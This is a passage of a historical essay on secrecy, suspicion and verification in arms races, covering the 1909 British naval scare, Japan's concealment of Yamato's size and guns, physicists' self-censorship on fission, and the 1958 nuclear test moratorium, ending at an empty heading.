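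This was restraint by example, and Germany had not agreed to reciprocate. Grey said that the Germans considered their programme to be based on their own needs, and that they would not build more if Britain built a hundred dreadnoughts, or fewer if Britain stopped building altogether.

Britain could risk the experiment as long as it built faster than anyone else. Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, explains that British yards could start later than a rival and still finish first. Under Fearon's condition for a self-enforcing agreement, a state gains little from cheating if the response comes after only a short delay. Britain's fast shipyards kept that delay short, and the Admiralty, which ran the navy, worried when it began to doubt that they were still the fastest.

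### The evidence of early building

Britain had no secret service until the end of 1909, and the navy had only £500 a year for secret work. The navy relied on German newspapers, parliamentary debates and its naval attaché, an officer at the Berlin embassy who toured the shipyards. In October 1906 the attaché, Philip Dumas, reported that six German yards could each finish a battleship in two years if speed was the priority. This caused little alarm, because a dreadnought's heavy guns and their mountings took longer to make than its hull. Most of Germany's heavy guns and mountings came from the Krupp works at Essen, which grew by about five acres a year between 1903 and 1908. Krupp often let foreign officers look round, and in August 1907 Dumas saw two huge new workshops being built.

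In July 1908 the director of naval intelligence, Edmond Slade, concluded that Germany could soon lay down eight or nine battleships a year and complete them in two and a half to three years. The Admiralty had recently put Britain's maximum at six a year, each delivered two years after the order.

Rumours that Germany was starting ships early reached foreign attachés the same month. On 13 October a Berlin newspaper reported that the German navy had assigned two battleships of its 1909 programme to builders, about six months ahead of the usual date and before parliament had voted the money. Dumas's successor, Herbert Heath, confirmed the story and in November added that the builders were collecting material.

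One of the contracts had gone to the Schichau yard in Danzig, which Heath had twice asked to visit without success. In early 1909 Schichau also turned away Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer at the British arms firm Vickers. Dawson walked out on the ice in front of the yard and saw the keel of a large battleship whose contract was not officially due until 1 April. At Blohm und Voss in Hamburg he could enter only the commercial part of the yard. From there he could see that the firm had laid down no unknown warships, though it was assembling material for one. Dawson also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour and heavy guns, for the second half of 1909. All the main British arms firms together used about that much in a year.

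Such reports were correct about the early contracts, although the British chancellor of the exchequer, David Lloyd George, dismissed them as contractors' gossip. At the end of March 1909 Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, admitted that he had promised contracts for a battleship and a battle cruiser the previous autumn. He said that he had wanted a better price, that the builders would get no money before parliament voted it, and that the shipbuilder Schichau had started early to avoid laying off workers. He still expected the ships to be delivered 36 months after 1 April 1909.

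The Admiralty had probably heard a similar explanation before the scare began. Dumas later wrote that in the first week of August 1908 he had told the Admiralty that the Germans were starting ships early to give their yards work during a slump. Admiral Fisher, the navy's professional head, gave slack work in the German dockyards as the reason in a letter of 14 August. McKenna also told the Commons that Krupp had needed to expand a great deal anyway to meet the larger programme in Germany's published navy law of 1908.

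A navy that planned to finish its ships early would have placed contracts in advance and stockpiled materials, but a navy that wanted to lower costs and keep its shipyards busy might have done the same. There was good evidence that Germany had started early, but it did not establish the reason.

### Forecasts, orders and results

| German dreadnoughts | Number |
|---|---|
| Expected by spring 1912 from the published timetable | 13 |
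| Admiralty forecast for spring 1912 if four ships were running early | 17 |
| Possible by spring 1912 if Germany did the same again the next year | 21 |
| German declaration of March 1909 | Fewer than 13 until the end of 1912 |
| Actually finished by spring 1912 | 10 |

Britain would have 16 dreadnoughts by then, or 20 if it ordered four extra ships. The argument for the extra ships therefore depended on whether Germany would have 13 or 17. McKenna presented his estimates to the Commons on 16 March 1909. The Spectator (1909) summarised his difficulty as being that Britain no longer knew how fast Germany was building, though it had recently thought it knew.

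Britain ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908. The 1909 estimates provided for four and allowed the government to prepare for four more if they proved necessary. The opposition demanded all eight at once and moved a vote of censure. On 26 July McKenna announced that the government would build the second four as well and have them ready by March 1912. The following year's naval estimates came to £40.6 million, which he called gigantic when he presented them (Hansard, 14 March 1910). Germany did not reach 21 dreadnoughts until after the First World War had begun.

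Seligmann makes a good case that the Admiralty believed its own forecasts, though historians have suspected it of exaggerating the danger to get more ships. McKenna was a critic of military spending when he took the post, and he risked his career by demanding eight ships. The junior admirals on the Admiralty's board threatened to resign together. One of them gave the figures 17 and 21 in a private letter to a fellow officer, whom he had no reason to mislead.

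They were wrong about building times. Slade calculated that early ordering put German ships about fourteen months ahead of the British ships of the same year. Germany would have kept that lead if both countries built a battleship in two years, but German yards still took 36 to 40 months to build a large warship. Britain could therefore start 12 to 16 months later and finish at about the same time, so the head start gave Germany very little advantage.

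Seligmann blames the slow pace on hasty design changes, failed or late inspections, and a monopoly supplier of armour plate that rarely delivered on time. Visitors to the yards saw excellent machinery and good organisation, and the surviving intelligence papers hardly mention these delays. The two ships with early contracts did not enter service early. The Admiralty had wrongly inferred that Germany would finish ahead of its timetable because it had, in fact, begun ahead of it.

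### Grey's proposal to exchange information

In early 1909 the German government gave Grey an accurate forecast. It said it would not speed up its programme, would not have 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912, and would not have the two ships promised in advance ready for trials before April 1912. It called this a declaration of intention, not an undertaking.

Grey accepted the declaration as honest but pointed out that Germany could stockpile guns and turrets without contradicting it, and then build quickly if relations worsened. He suggested that the two navies exchange figures on their spending and the progress of their ships, through their attachés or in some other way that satisfied both. He thought messages relayed by diplomats would never end the suspicion. He also understood why Germany might refuse a wider agreement on naval spending. Britain would insist on keeping the larger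 fleet, and the German government would have to explain to its public why it was helping Britain do so.

Nothing came of the idea in time to affect the British programme. In May Heath reported that he still could not get into Schichau's yard, and remarked that it would have been interesting to see how far the new battleship had advanced in seven weeks. In July McKenna said that Britain was always willing to make an arrangement but had to build if none was made.

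A single visit to Danzig might have made matters worse, since Heath would have seen a keel laid too early. Several visits over a year would have been more useful because they would have shown how slowly the ship was progressing. But even then the British might not have been satisfied. Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office clerk, wrote that what mattered was what the Germans could do when the need arose, whatever they said they were doing or intended to do. By that standard, Germany could have reassured Britain only by having fewer shipyards and a smaller Krupp, however slowly it built.

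### Secrecy, suspicion and rivalry in 1909

German secrecy increased, but mainly at Schichau's yard. In 1905 the attaché before Dumas wrote that he had visited all the German yards in the previous fifteen months. By the time the rumours began in 1908, Schichau's was closed to Heath. Elsewhere outsiders could still see a good deal. In 1909 an Argentine commission toured Krupp's works and several shipyards and then described them to the Admiralty. A newspaper reported the early contracts within about three months of the first rumours.

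The Anglo-German rivalry would have produced a large British programme even without the scare. Germany's navy law provided for an eventual fleet of 33 dreadnoughts, and Grey said Britain would have to rebuild its whole fleet in response, whether Germany built quickly or slowly. McKenna also made two arguments that did not depend on Germany having placed contracts early. He justified the second four ships in July partly by new Italian and Austrian programmes of four dreadnoughts each, and he argued that Britain would lose its superiority in ten or fifteen years if it kept laying down no more ships than a rival.

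Suspicion did affect the number and the timing. Some ministers opposed a big programme, and Fisher wrote that he would not accept four ships. Seligmann concludes that the intelligence about early building finally persuaded the cabinet. False suspicion about building speed therefore probably accounts for much of the difference between four ships and eight in 1909. The decision to give up on restraint by example had a sounder basis, because three years of that restraint had produced eight British ships and eleven German ones.

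Germans mistrusted Britain too. Grey had heard that many Germans feared a British attack, an idea he called wild, and 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, describes that fear alongside the British suspicion of secret shipbuilding. Grey thought both fears grew worse every time a British minister cited Germany in a debate to justify more ships.

### Japan leaves the naval treaties

After the war the main naval powers did agree to limits. According to the treaty text on ibiblio, an online archive, the Washington Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) each, and Japan 315,000. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. In the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930, the parties also agreed to start building almost no capital ships before 1937.

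Japan abandoned this restraint publicly. The Harvard Crimson (1934) reported that in November 1934 Britain was still trying to avert a naval race, although diplomats already expected Japan to renounce the Washington Treaty. Japan gave notice at the end of December, and the treaty expired two years later. In January 1936 the Japanese delegation left another conference in London after the other powers refused to accept a Japanese fleet as large as theirs.

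Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty without Japan that March. It kept the limit of 35,000 tons and cut the maximum gun calibre from 16 inches to 14, but the old calibre would return if any of the Washington powers stayed out. In late 1936 British diplomats were seeking a "semi-official" assurance that Japan had no plans for guns above 14 inches, according to a State Department telegram to the US ambassador in Japan. Japan never accepted the lower limit, so the maximum went back to 16 inches.

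The US attaché in Tokyo, Fred Rogers, reported in 1936 that Japan had designs for warships of 45,000 to 55,000 tons. He quoted the navy minister's secret testimony to the Japanese parliament that freedom from the treaties would let Japan build ships suited to its own needs, "thereby gaining an advantage which obviates the necessity for numerical equality". Japan could not match the American fleet in numbers, so it planned to build better ships.

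In a statement that the US State Department received from its Tokyo embassy, the Japanese navy said it intended to keep its construction secret, arguing that publishing its plans would weaken national defence and drag Japan into a ruinous naval competition. This argument resembles the race models in which rivals take fewer risks when they know less about each other. Japan's secrecy did not prevent a competition, though it may have limited how far its rivals went.

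Japan laid the keel of the first new battleship, Yamato, at the Kure navy yard on 4 November 1937. Weapons and Warfare (2020), a military history site, describes large alterations to the shipyards beforehand and camouflage netting to hide the work. From the start of the programme, the navy also gave the ship's 46-centimetre (18.1-inch) guns a false name, "special type 40 cm".

### The request for assurances in 1938

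Foreign attachés soon knew that Japan had a large project under way. In January 1938 Harold Bemis, who had succeeded Rogers, reported that Japan was building two battleships well above 35,000 tons and planned a third and perhaps a fourth. On 5 February Britain, the United States and France sent Japan separate but similar notes asking about its plans for capital ships and cruisers. *Strong Cruisers*, a press report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, described the British note as virtually an ultimatum with a time limit. If Japan did not reveal its intentions, Britain would use an "escalator" clause in the 1936 treaty to build beyond the treaty's limits.

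Japan replied on 12 February. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told the Commons that Japan regretted it could not give the information and assurances Britain wanted (Hansard, 14 February 1938). Officials in Washington took the reply as a direct challenge to an unlimited building race, according to *Details Refused*, another report in the archive. Japanese naval circles called the request a diplomatic blunder and an affront.

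The refusal proved nothing by itself, because the Japanese navy had already announced that it would keep its secrets whatever it was building. The three governments should have expected a refusal even if Japan was keeping to 35,000 tons. The real evidence came from the attachés, but their reports were private, and a government cannot easily cite private reports to justify larger ships to its partners and its public. It could cite the official refusal, which was public and reached all three governments in the same week.

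It was also useful under the treaty. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, the limit on tonnage did not rise automatically when a country stayed out, so the remaining parties had to negotiate a new one. Britain wanted about 42,000 tons, enough for a balanced ship with nine 16-inch guns, according to a summary of American cables on The Black Vault, a document archive. Britain saw about 47,000 tons and twelve guns as the next logical step. On 30 June 1938 the three governments signed a protocol that set the limit at 45,000 tons and left the maximum calibre at 16 inches (that day's Hansard records the announcement). Italy joined in December.

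So the three powers responded to Japan by keeping their agreement and raising its ceiling rather than dropping all limits. This reduced each one's temptation to break the agreement.

Suspicion was probably not the main cause of the new race. Japan had publicly rejected the old ratio more than three years earlier, and the US Navy did not expect it to respect the remaining limits, according to *Strong Cruisers*. If Japan had truthfully promised to stay under 35,000 tons, the other powers would have had less reason to raise the limit and no Japanese refusal to cite. But Japan could not have made that promise honestly because Yamato was already under construction, and it would still have demanded a fleet equal to theirs.

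### What the West thought Japan was building

Yamato displaced 62,315 tons and carried nine 18.1-inch guns. NavWeaps, drawing mainly on John Prados's book *Combined Fleet Decoded*, traces what the Americans believed about the ship over nine years. The table's estimate for November 1941 comes from *Japan Intended to Launch Two Battleships in 1941* (2024), a post on the blog Warships Research.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Tons | Main guns |
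|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | US attaché in Tokyo | 45,000–55,000 | None given |
| 1938 | British, French and German attachés | 45,000 | Probably twelve 16-inch |
| November 1941 | US attaché in Tokyo | 40,000 | Nine 16-inch |
| October 1942 | US Office of Naval Intelligence | 35,000 | Nine 16-inch |
| Spring 1943 | US Pacific Fleet intelligence | None given | Nine 17.7-inch |
| February 1944 | US analysts with an aerial photograph | At least 60,000 | Nine 18-inch |
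| August 1944 | US Office of Naval Intelligence | 40,000 | Doubted any above 16-inch |
| Actual | | 62,315 | Nine 18.1-inch |

The estimates of size grew less accurate for six years. The attachés' estimates in 1938 were about 17,000 tons too low, and by October 1942, with Yamato in service, naval intelligence's estimate was 27,000 tons too low. The false name for the guns appeared even in secret communications. In October 1943 the Americans intercepted a message about "special type 40 cm" ammunition, which helped convince them that the guns were 16-inch.

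When an aerial photograph pointed to 18-inch guns, American ship designers calculated that a ship carrying them would need at least 60,000 tons, and argued that it would be impractical. In June 1944 a captured clerk repeated the Japanese navy's jokes about the "special type" guns, which persuaded the fleet's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton. Staff officers were using the correct calibre by April 1945, so Weapons and Warfare goes too far in saying that the Americans learned the truth only after the war. But some Americans were still wrong very late in the war. *The Truth about Japan's "Mystery Ships"*, an American article written after the battles of October 1944, put Yamato at about 45,000 tons, probably with 16-inch guns.

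Japan's secrecy therefore had a military benefit. Its rivals set a new limit on battleships without knowing Yamato's size or armament. Yamato displaced 38% more than the limit allowed, and its guns were two inches larger. Even if the rivals had known, they might not have built ships as large, partly because American battleships had to fit through the Panama Canal.

### Could espionage verify limits on capital ships?

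Coe and Vaynman use the interwar treaties as evidence for their theory of when arms control works. They argue that governments could limit capital ships without inspections because spies, attachés and newspapers were enough to verify compliance. The ships were massive, were usually built in the open, and took years to finish, which left time to detect a violation and respond. In 1932 the British Admiralty thought inspections were unnecessary for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns because there could be "no real doubt" about either. It accepted that small excesses in tonnage might escape notice but expected to detect large ones.

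Both cases support this for the number of ships. Within about three months of Yamato's keel-laying, Bemis had reported two battleships under construction and plans for more. In 1909 Dawson could see from the ice outside a German yard what stood on a slipway. A treaty banning all new battleships, as the London treaty largely did until the end of 1936, would have been hard to break unnoticed.

The Admiralty was wrong about the guns. Japan concealed their calibre from most American analysts for more than six years after laying the keel, including more than two years when the ship was at sea.

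Whether espionage would have exposed a breach of a tonnage limit depends on the limit. In 1938 the attachés could tell that the new ships exceeded the old treaty's limit of 35,000 tons, so espionage would have exposed a breach of that treaty. But most of them estimated 45,000 tons and 16-inch guns, exactly the limits in the new protocol. If Japan had signed the protocol and then built Yamato anyway, these estimates would have implied that the ship complied, and the attachés would have missed an excess of 17,000 tons, far more than the Admiralty was prepared to tolerate.

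Yamato is a harsh test of Coe and Vaynman's claim, which concerns treaties that Japan had already left. If Japan had still been bound by them, it might have found such elaborate concealment harder to explain. The German case shows that long building times, which Coe and Vaynman count as a safeguard, protect the other side only if it knows roughly how long the building will take. In 1909 Britain counted the German ships fairly well but misjudged their completion dates so badly that it forecast 17 finished ships when there would be ten.

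Inspectors could have checked the size of Yamato's guns with a simple measurement, but that size was the fact Japan had most reason to hide. Japan was relying on the guns to make up for its smaller fleet, and a richer rival that learned their size in 1938 would have had more than three years to design a response before the ship entered service.

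## The silence on nuclear fission, 1939–1945

Unlike the Japanese navy, which routinely kept its plans secret, nuclear physicists in the 1930s published almost everything they found, so it is possible to date when they stopped. In the United States, they stopped about eighteen months after the discovery of fission made a nuclear weapon conceivable. The Second World War began during those eighteen months.

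In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process physicists soon called fission. If each split released enough new neutrons to cause further splits, the resulting chain reaction would release an enormous amount of energy. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, describe the possibility of a bomb as common knowledge in 1939. Most nuclear physicists thought it too distant to examine carefully, and assumed that the next generation would build such a weapon, if anyone did.

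### Szilard's campaign of 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began worrying about chain reactions in 1933, before anyone knew of fission. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the versions he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for money.

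Szilard was in New York when he heard about fission in January 1939. He took his worries about a chain reaction to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen.

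On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists in New York might decide to hold back results on neutrons, and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on uranium, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy. No cable had come by mid-March, when Joliot's group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment.

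The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, talked Fermi into asking the journal to delay printing. When the French report appeared, Fermi said there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, on which a chain reaction depended. He also thought the French would have to agree to secrecy if the Americans kept withholding their results, because the Americans would know Joliot's results without his knowing theirs.

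On 31 March Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a full plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals, to record who had found what first, but the editors would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists soon promised to help, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that anyone could keep truly important results from military experts.

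Joliot refused in early April. On 7 April his group sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which the journal printed on 22 April. The Columbia group also released its own papers. The French estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and three scientists alerted the German authorities in two letters. Open publication helped to start official research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

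### Why the French published

Violations were easy to detect, because a group that broke the agreement would do so in print, where all the others could read it. But a single violation would end the agreement, because little would be left to protect once the number of neutrons released per fission was published. The group that published it would still keep the credit.

Joliot's team wanted that credit partly because it would help them raise money for industrial nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They would lose it if they waited and somebody else published. They could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics department were promoting it. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the plan more plausible. The French also expected copies of the private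 manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

A false alarm added to their doubts. On 24 February the news agency Science Service had reported that the Washington group had seen neutrons from uranium. These neutrons emerged seconds after fission and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. A second release in March wrongly described the French result as a confirmation of the American one. Joliot's team cited the February report when it told Weisskopf that his proposal came too late. Szilard cabled back that the Washington result was harmless and that the group had promised to cooperate. The French published anyway, so the mistake was probably not decisive.

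### How American physicists came to withhold papers

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission and other subjects of possible military use. Scientists in the United States and the Soviet Union, which were still neutral, kept publishing.

Szilard began by holding back his own calculations, finished in February 1940, which suggested that a nuclear reactor could probably sustain a controlled chain reaction. He asked the *Physical Review* not to print them until further notice. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student working with Fermi, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard recognised that this was a sacrifice for a physicist who had not yet made a name, and he suggested to the government's uranium committee that people in that position receive extra pay. The committee did almost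 nothing. At its meeting on 27 April an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists might censor themselves.

The worst quarrel was over graphite. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and graphite, a form of carbon, seemed the only practical choice. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's absorption and found it extremely small. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist who had let the 1939 papers go ahead, had changed his mind about secrecy and finally asked Fermi to withhold the result.

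German scientists measured the same quantity later that year, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to deuterium, the rare form of hydrogen in heavy water, but never obtained enough. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. It would at least have given the Germans a reason to repeat their measurement.

Other papers were even more dangerous. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a manuscript predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. Turner had not realised that this was the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that he was keeping a paper of his own secret, hinting at an official policy that did not exist, and Turner asked the journal to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson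 of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the same process without seeing its connection with fission.

Scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already chairing a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and had begun writing to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send him any paper related to fission. His committee would clear the harmless papers and show the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Authors could expect eventual publication with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all publication of American fission research. The government played no part in this, and the country would not enter the war for well over a year.

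Breit succeeded with the authority of an established institution behind him, and nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office. A rival group abroad was also much less likely to publish first than when Szilard had tried in 1939. British and French physicists had been withholding papers since September 1939, and by June 1940 the German army was pursuing what remained of the French group. Protecting authors' claims to priority cannot explain Breit's success, because Szilard's plan had protected them too.

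Some of this secrecy was due to the war rather than to the approaching weapon. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier but now felt that the country was "essentially on a war basis". In Britain, France and Germany the silence covered military subjects in general, so it is weak evidence about fission in particular. The American case is better evidence that a near breakthrough increases secrecy, because the United States was still neutral and Breit's subcommittee dealt specifically with uranium. The physicists also became more secretive as their results became more dangerous. Most had been willing to publish in 1939, when a bomb seemed to require tons of natural uranium. By mid-1940 the Americans were withholding the graphite figure and the route to plutonium. In Britain that spring, Otto Frisch and Rudolf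 Peierls had concluded that enough uranium-235, the rare fissionable form, could be isolated to make a bomb, and they did not publish either.

The US Army took charge of building the bomb in 1942, under the name Manhattan Project, and replaced the physicists' voluntary arrangement with military security. Censorship also spread to the press. The New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017) describes a confidential note that the director of the Office of Censorship sent to 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and all radio stations on 28 June 1943. He asked them not to mention atomic energy, fission, heavy water or cyclotrons, among other subjects. Any foreign agent who obtained a copy would have had a list of topics worth investigating.

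### Flerov's letter and the spies' reports

The silence was publicly reported. TIME wrote that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, and that scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of American scientific publications. It also said the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because it had so little new research it could print.

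In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. Most Soviet nuclear research stopped after the German invasion of June 1941. Flerov joined the armed forces and tried to persuade his former colleagues to resume the research. According to The New York Review of Books, he became more determined when he found that American journals were printing no new papers on nuclear physics, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin. He warned that once the West had a bomb "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work, as translated in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

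Accounts differ on the dates. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) dates the letter to mid-1942 and says the Western papers stopped appearing in autumn 1941. *Uchastie v atomnom proekte SSSR* (Dyakov and Gurevich, 2013), a history of the Leningrad institute where Flerov had worked, says they stopped in mid-1940, which fits the start of Breit's censorship.

Stalin probably never saw Flerov's letter, though the Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) gives the popular version of the story, in which he promptly set up a bomb programme in response. Dyakov and Gurevich report that one of Flerov's appeals reached Sergei Kaftanov, the government's representative for science. Kaftanov and the physicist Abram Ioffe proposed a nuclear weapons research centre in the spring of 1942, so Flerov may have had some influence through Kaftanov.

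But Moscow already had much better evidence. In September 1941 its intelligence station in London reported a British committee's conclusion that a bomb could be ready in two years. By October Soviet intelligence had the text of one of the two reports by Britain's MAUD Committee, which had studied whether a bomb was feasible. On 10 March 1942 Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, summarised the British work in a letter addressed to Stalin. Flerov had only an inference from missing papers, and he sent it to Stalin about six months after the London station's report.

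Some of the espionage was much less reliable. *Yellow Notebook #1* (Vassiliev, 2008), a set of notes from Soviet intelligence files, records a third-hand report from November 1941 about an American professor, Harold Urey, and two colleagues in London. They were supposedly adjusting the power of a new explosive so that the aeroplane dropping it would have time to get more than 200 miles away.

Soviet leaders distrusted even the good reports. Stalin dismissed the first ones as disinformation meant to divert resources from the war, according to Shamberg, and History Today's *Radioactive Leak* attributes a similar suspicion to Beria. Flerov's observation could have helped because it did not depend on spies. A foreign government could plant a false document fairly easily, but to fake the gap in the journals it would have had to get its physicists to withhold real discoveries for most of two years.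 It is unknown whether Stalin or Beria ever considered this.

The missing papers may have had more effect through Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific intelligence for the secret police. He also noticed the gap, concluded that uranium research had become secret for military reasons, and asked Soviet stations in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to find the laboratories involved. Shamberg does not date this request, so it is unclear whether the London report of September 1941 was a response to it. Still, Kvasnikov used weak evidence well by treating the silence as a reason to look for firmer evidence.

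Russian accounts of the bomb's origins need some caution. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, describes a bitter dispute over how to divide the credit between scientists and the intelligence services. There are also other candidates for the decisive event, such as a captured notebook that Builo discusses in *The Secret of the "Atomic Notebook"*.

The Soviet response was slow, although open papers had already given Soviet physicists a good deal to work with. In February 1941 V. A. Maslov urged the defence commissar to pursue military uses of atomic energy, basing his case on studies, "most of them published abroad" (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). The authorities had largely ignored earlier proposals from his group at Kharkov. The State Committee of Defence (1942) did not order the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium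 research until 28 September 1942, when it also told the Academy to report by April 1943 on whether a bomb or uranium fuel was possible.

By April 1944 the main laboratory had just 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. That September its director, Igor Kurchatov, complained in *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, to Lavrenti Beria* (1944) that the situation was still "completely unsatisfactory". Stalin made the project his top priority only after the Americans destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. Neither the silence nor years of detailed espionage had persuaded him to do so.

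### One silence with several explanations

Flerov was right that the Americans had a secret project. The same reasoning would have given very uneven results elsewhere.

| Country | Start of the silence | State of fission work at the end of 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Mid-1940 | A working reactor and a large army programme to build a bomb |
| Britain | September 1939 | Government scientists had judged a bomb feasible |
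| Germany | September 1939 | Research continued without a working reactor |
| Soviet Union | 1941, when the invasion halted research | The government had just ordered work to resume |

By early 1942, many Soviet physicists had joined the army, and Kurchatov was helping to protect ships from magnetic mines. In 1941, two of his colleagues had sent a journal a review with a correct estimate of the critical mass, the amount of material needed for a chain reaction, but it did not appear until 1983. An American who had applied Flerov's reasoning to the Soviet Union in early 1942 would have wrongly suspected a secret bomb project.

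A sudden silence is therefore a sign of secret work, but a weak one in wartime, when scientists have many other reasons to stop publishing. It is a stronger sign when papers on one subject disappear while those on related subjects continue, as happened in America in 1940. Even then, an outsider can infer only that secret work is probably under way, not how far it has progressed.

### The fear of a German bomb

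The Allies made this second kind of mistake about Germany. They correctly believed that it had a nuclear project but badly overestimated the project's progress.

They had reasonable grounds for alarm. German chemists had discovered fission, and some of the world's best nuclear physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, had stayed in Germany. In a letter delivered to President Roosevelt in October 1939, Albert Einstein pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* recounts that the German army began assigning physicists to work on fission in September 1939. The Allies later learned that Germany wanted more heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway. All this was true, but it fit research on a reactor as well as it fit a serious effort to build a bomb. Soviet military intelligence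 had a similar report from its agent in Switzerland, who said that German nuclear research was very active under Hahn and Heisenberg.

To find out more, the United States sent the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe. In Strasbourg in November 1944, they found physicists' papers indicating that Germany was not close to building a bomb. In April 1945, they reached the last German reactor experiment, in a cave at Haigerloch in the south-west.

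Lowenhaupt, in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, an article that the CIA originally classified as secret, says that German scientists had almost achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction when the war ended. They had worked out most of reactor theory and could cast uranium metal, but their work was poorly coordinated and had little official support. Fermi's team in Chicago had achieved a chain reaction with graphite in December 1942, so the Germans were more than two years behind on this step, and most of the work of making a bomb came after it. A Soviet team that included Flerov also found that the German project had not advanced very far.

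Shamberg argues that only the war and the fear of a German bomb set off the work in Britain and the United States, and later in the Soviet Union. He adds that without them, perhaps nobody would have built nuclear weapons at that time, or possibly even in the twentieth century. The second claim is speculative, but the fear clearly drove Szilard and his friends. "We were very much afraid of the Nazis," Weisskopf recalled.

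Even so, the countries were at war and none had promised the others not to build a bomb, so in the German case there was no mutual restraint for suspicion to destroy. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, did later hold back from nuclear tests. The pact that physicists proposed in 1939 would have limited only what they published. The history of fission is therefore evidence that secrecy can increase as a weapon comes closer, but it cannot show whether an agreement would have survived that secrecy. The Americans also continued after the Alsos mission had shown that their fear of a German bomb was exaggerated, and they tested their first bomb on 16 July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered.

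## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 and did not resume for almost three years. Schelling wrote about this informal pause in 1960, and it is the closest historical match for the mutual restraint in the worked example.

### How the moratorium began

Fallout from atmospheric tests had created strong public pressure to stop them. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would end its tests if the Americans and British did the same. It had finished a large series nine days earlier, and the United States was about to begin one. President Eisenhower called the offer a "gimmick". He then proposed that experts from both sides study how to monitor a ban, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of efforts to verify a comprehensive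 test ban treaty (CTBT). The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August.

The next day Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year from 31 October, when treaty talks would begin, provided the Soviets did not resume testing. He would extend the pause if the sides were installing a control system and making progress on other arms control. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the date but criticised the time limit and the conditions. All three countries then carried out a last large series of tests before the deadline.

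The American promise to stop testing ran for a year and depended on progress towards inspections, while the Soviet one depended on what the West did. According to the *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Moscow's public position in 1961 was that any American test would free it to resume testing. Both promises covered only explosions, so either government could prepare for new tests without breaking its word. The American promise expired in the autumn of 1959, but neither side resumed testing then.

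### What seismographs could detect

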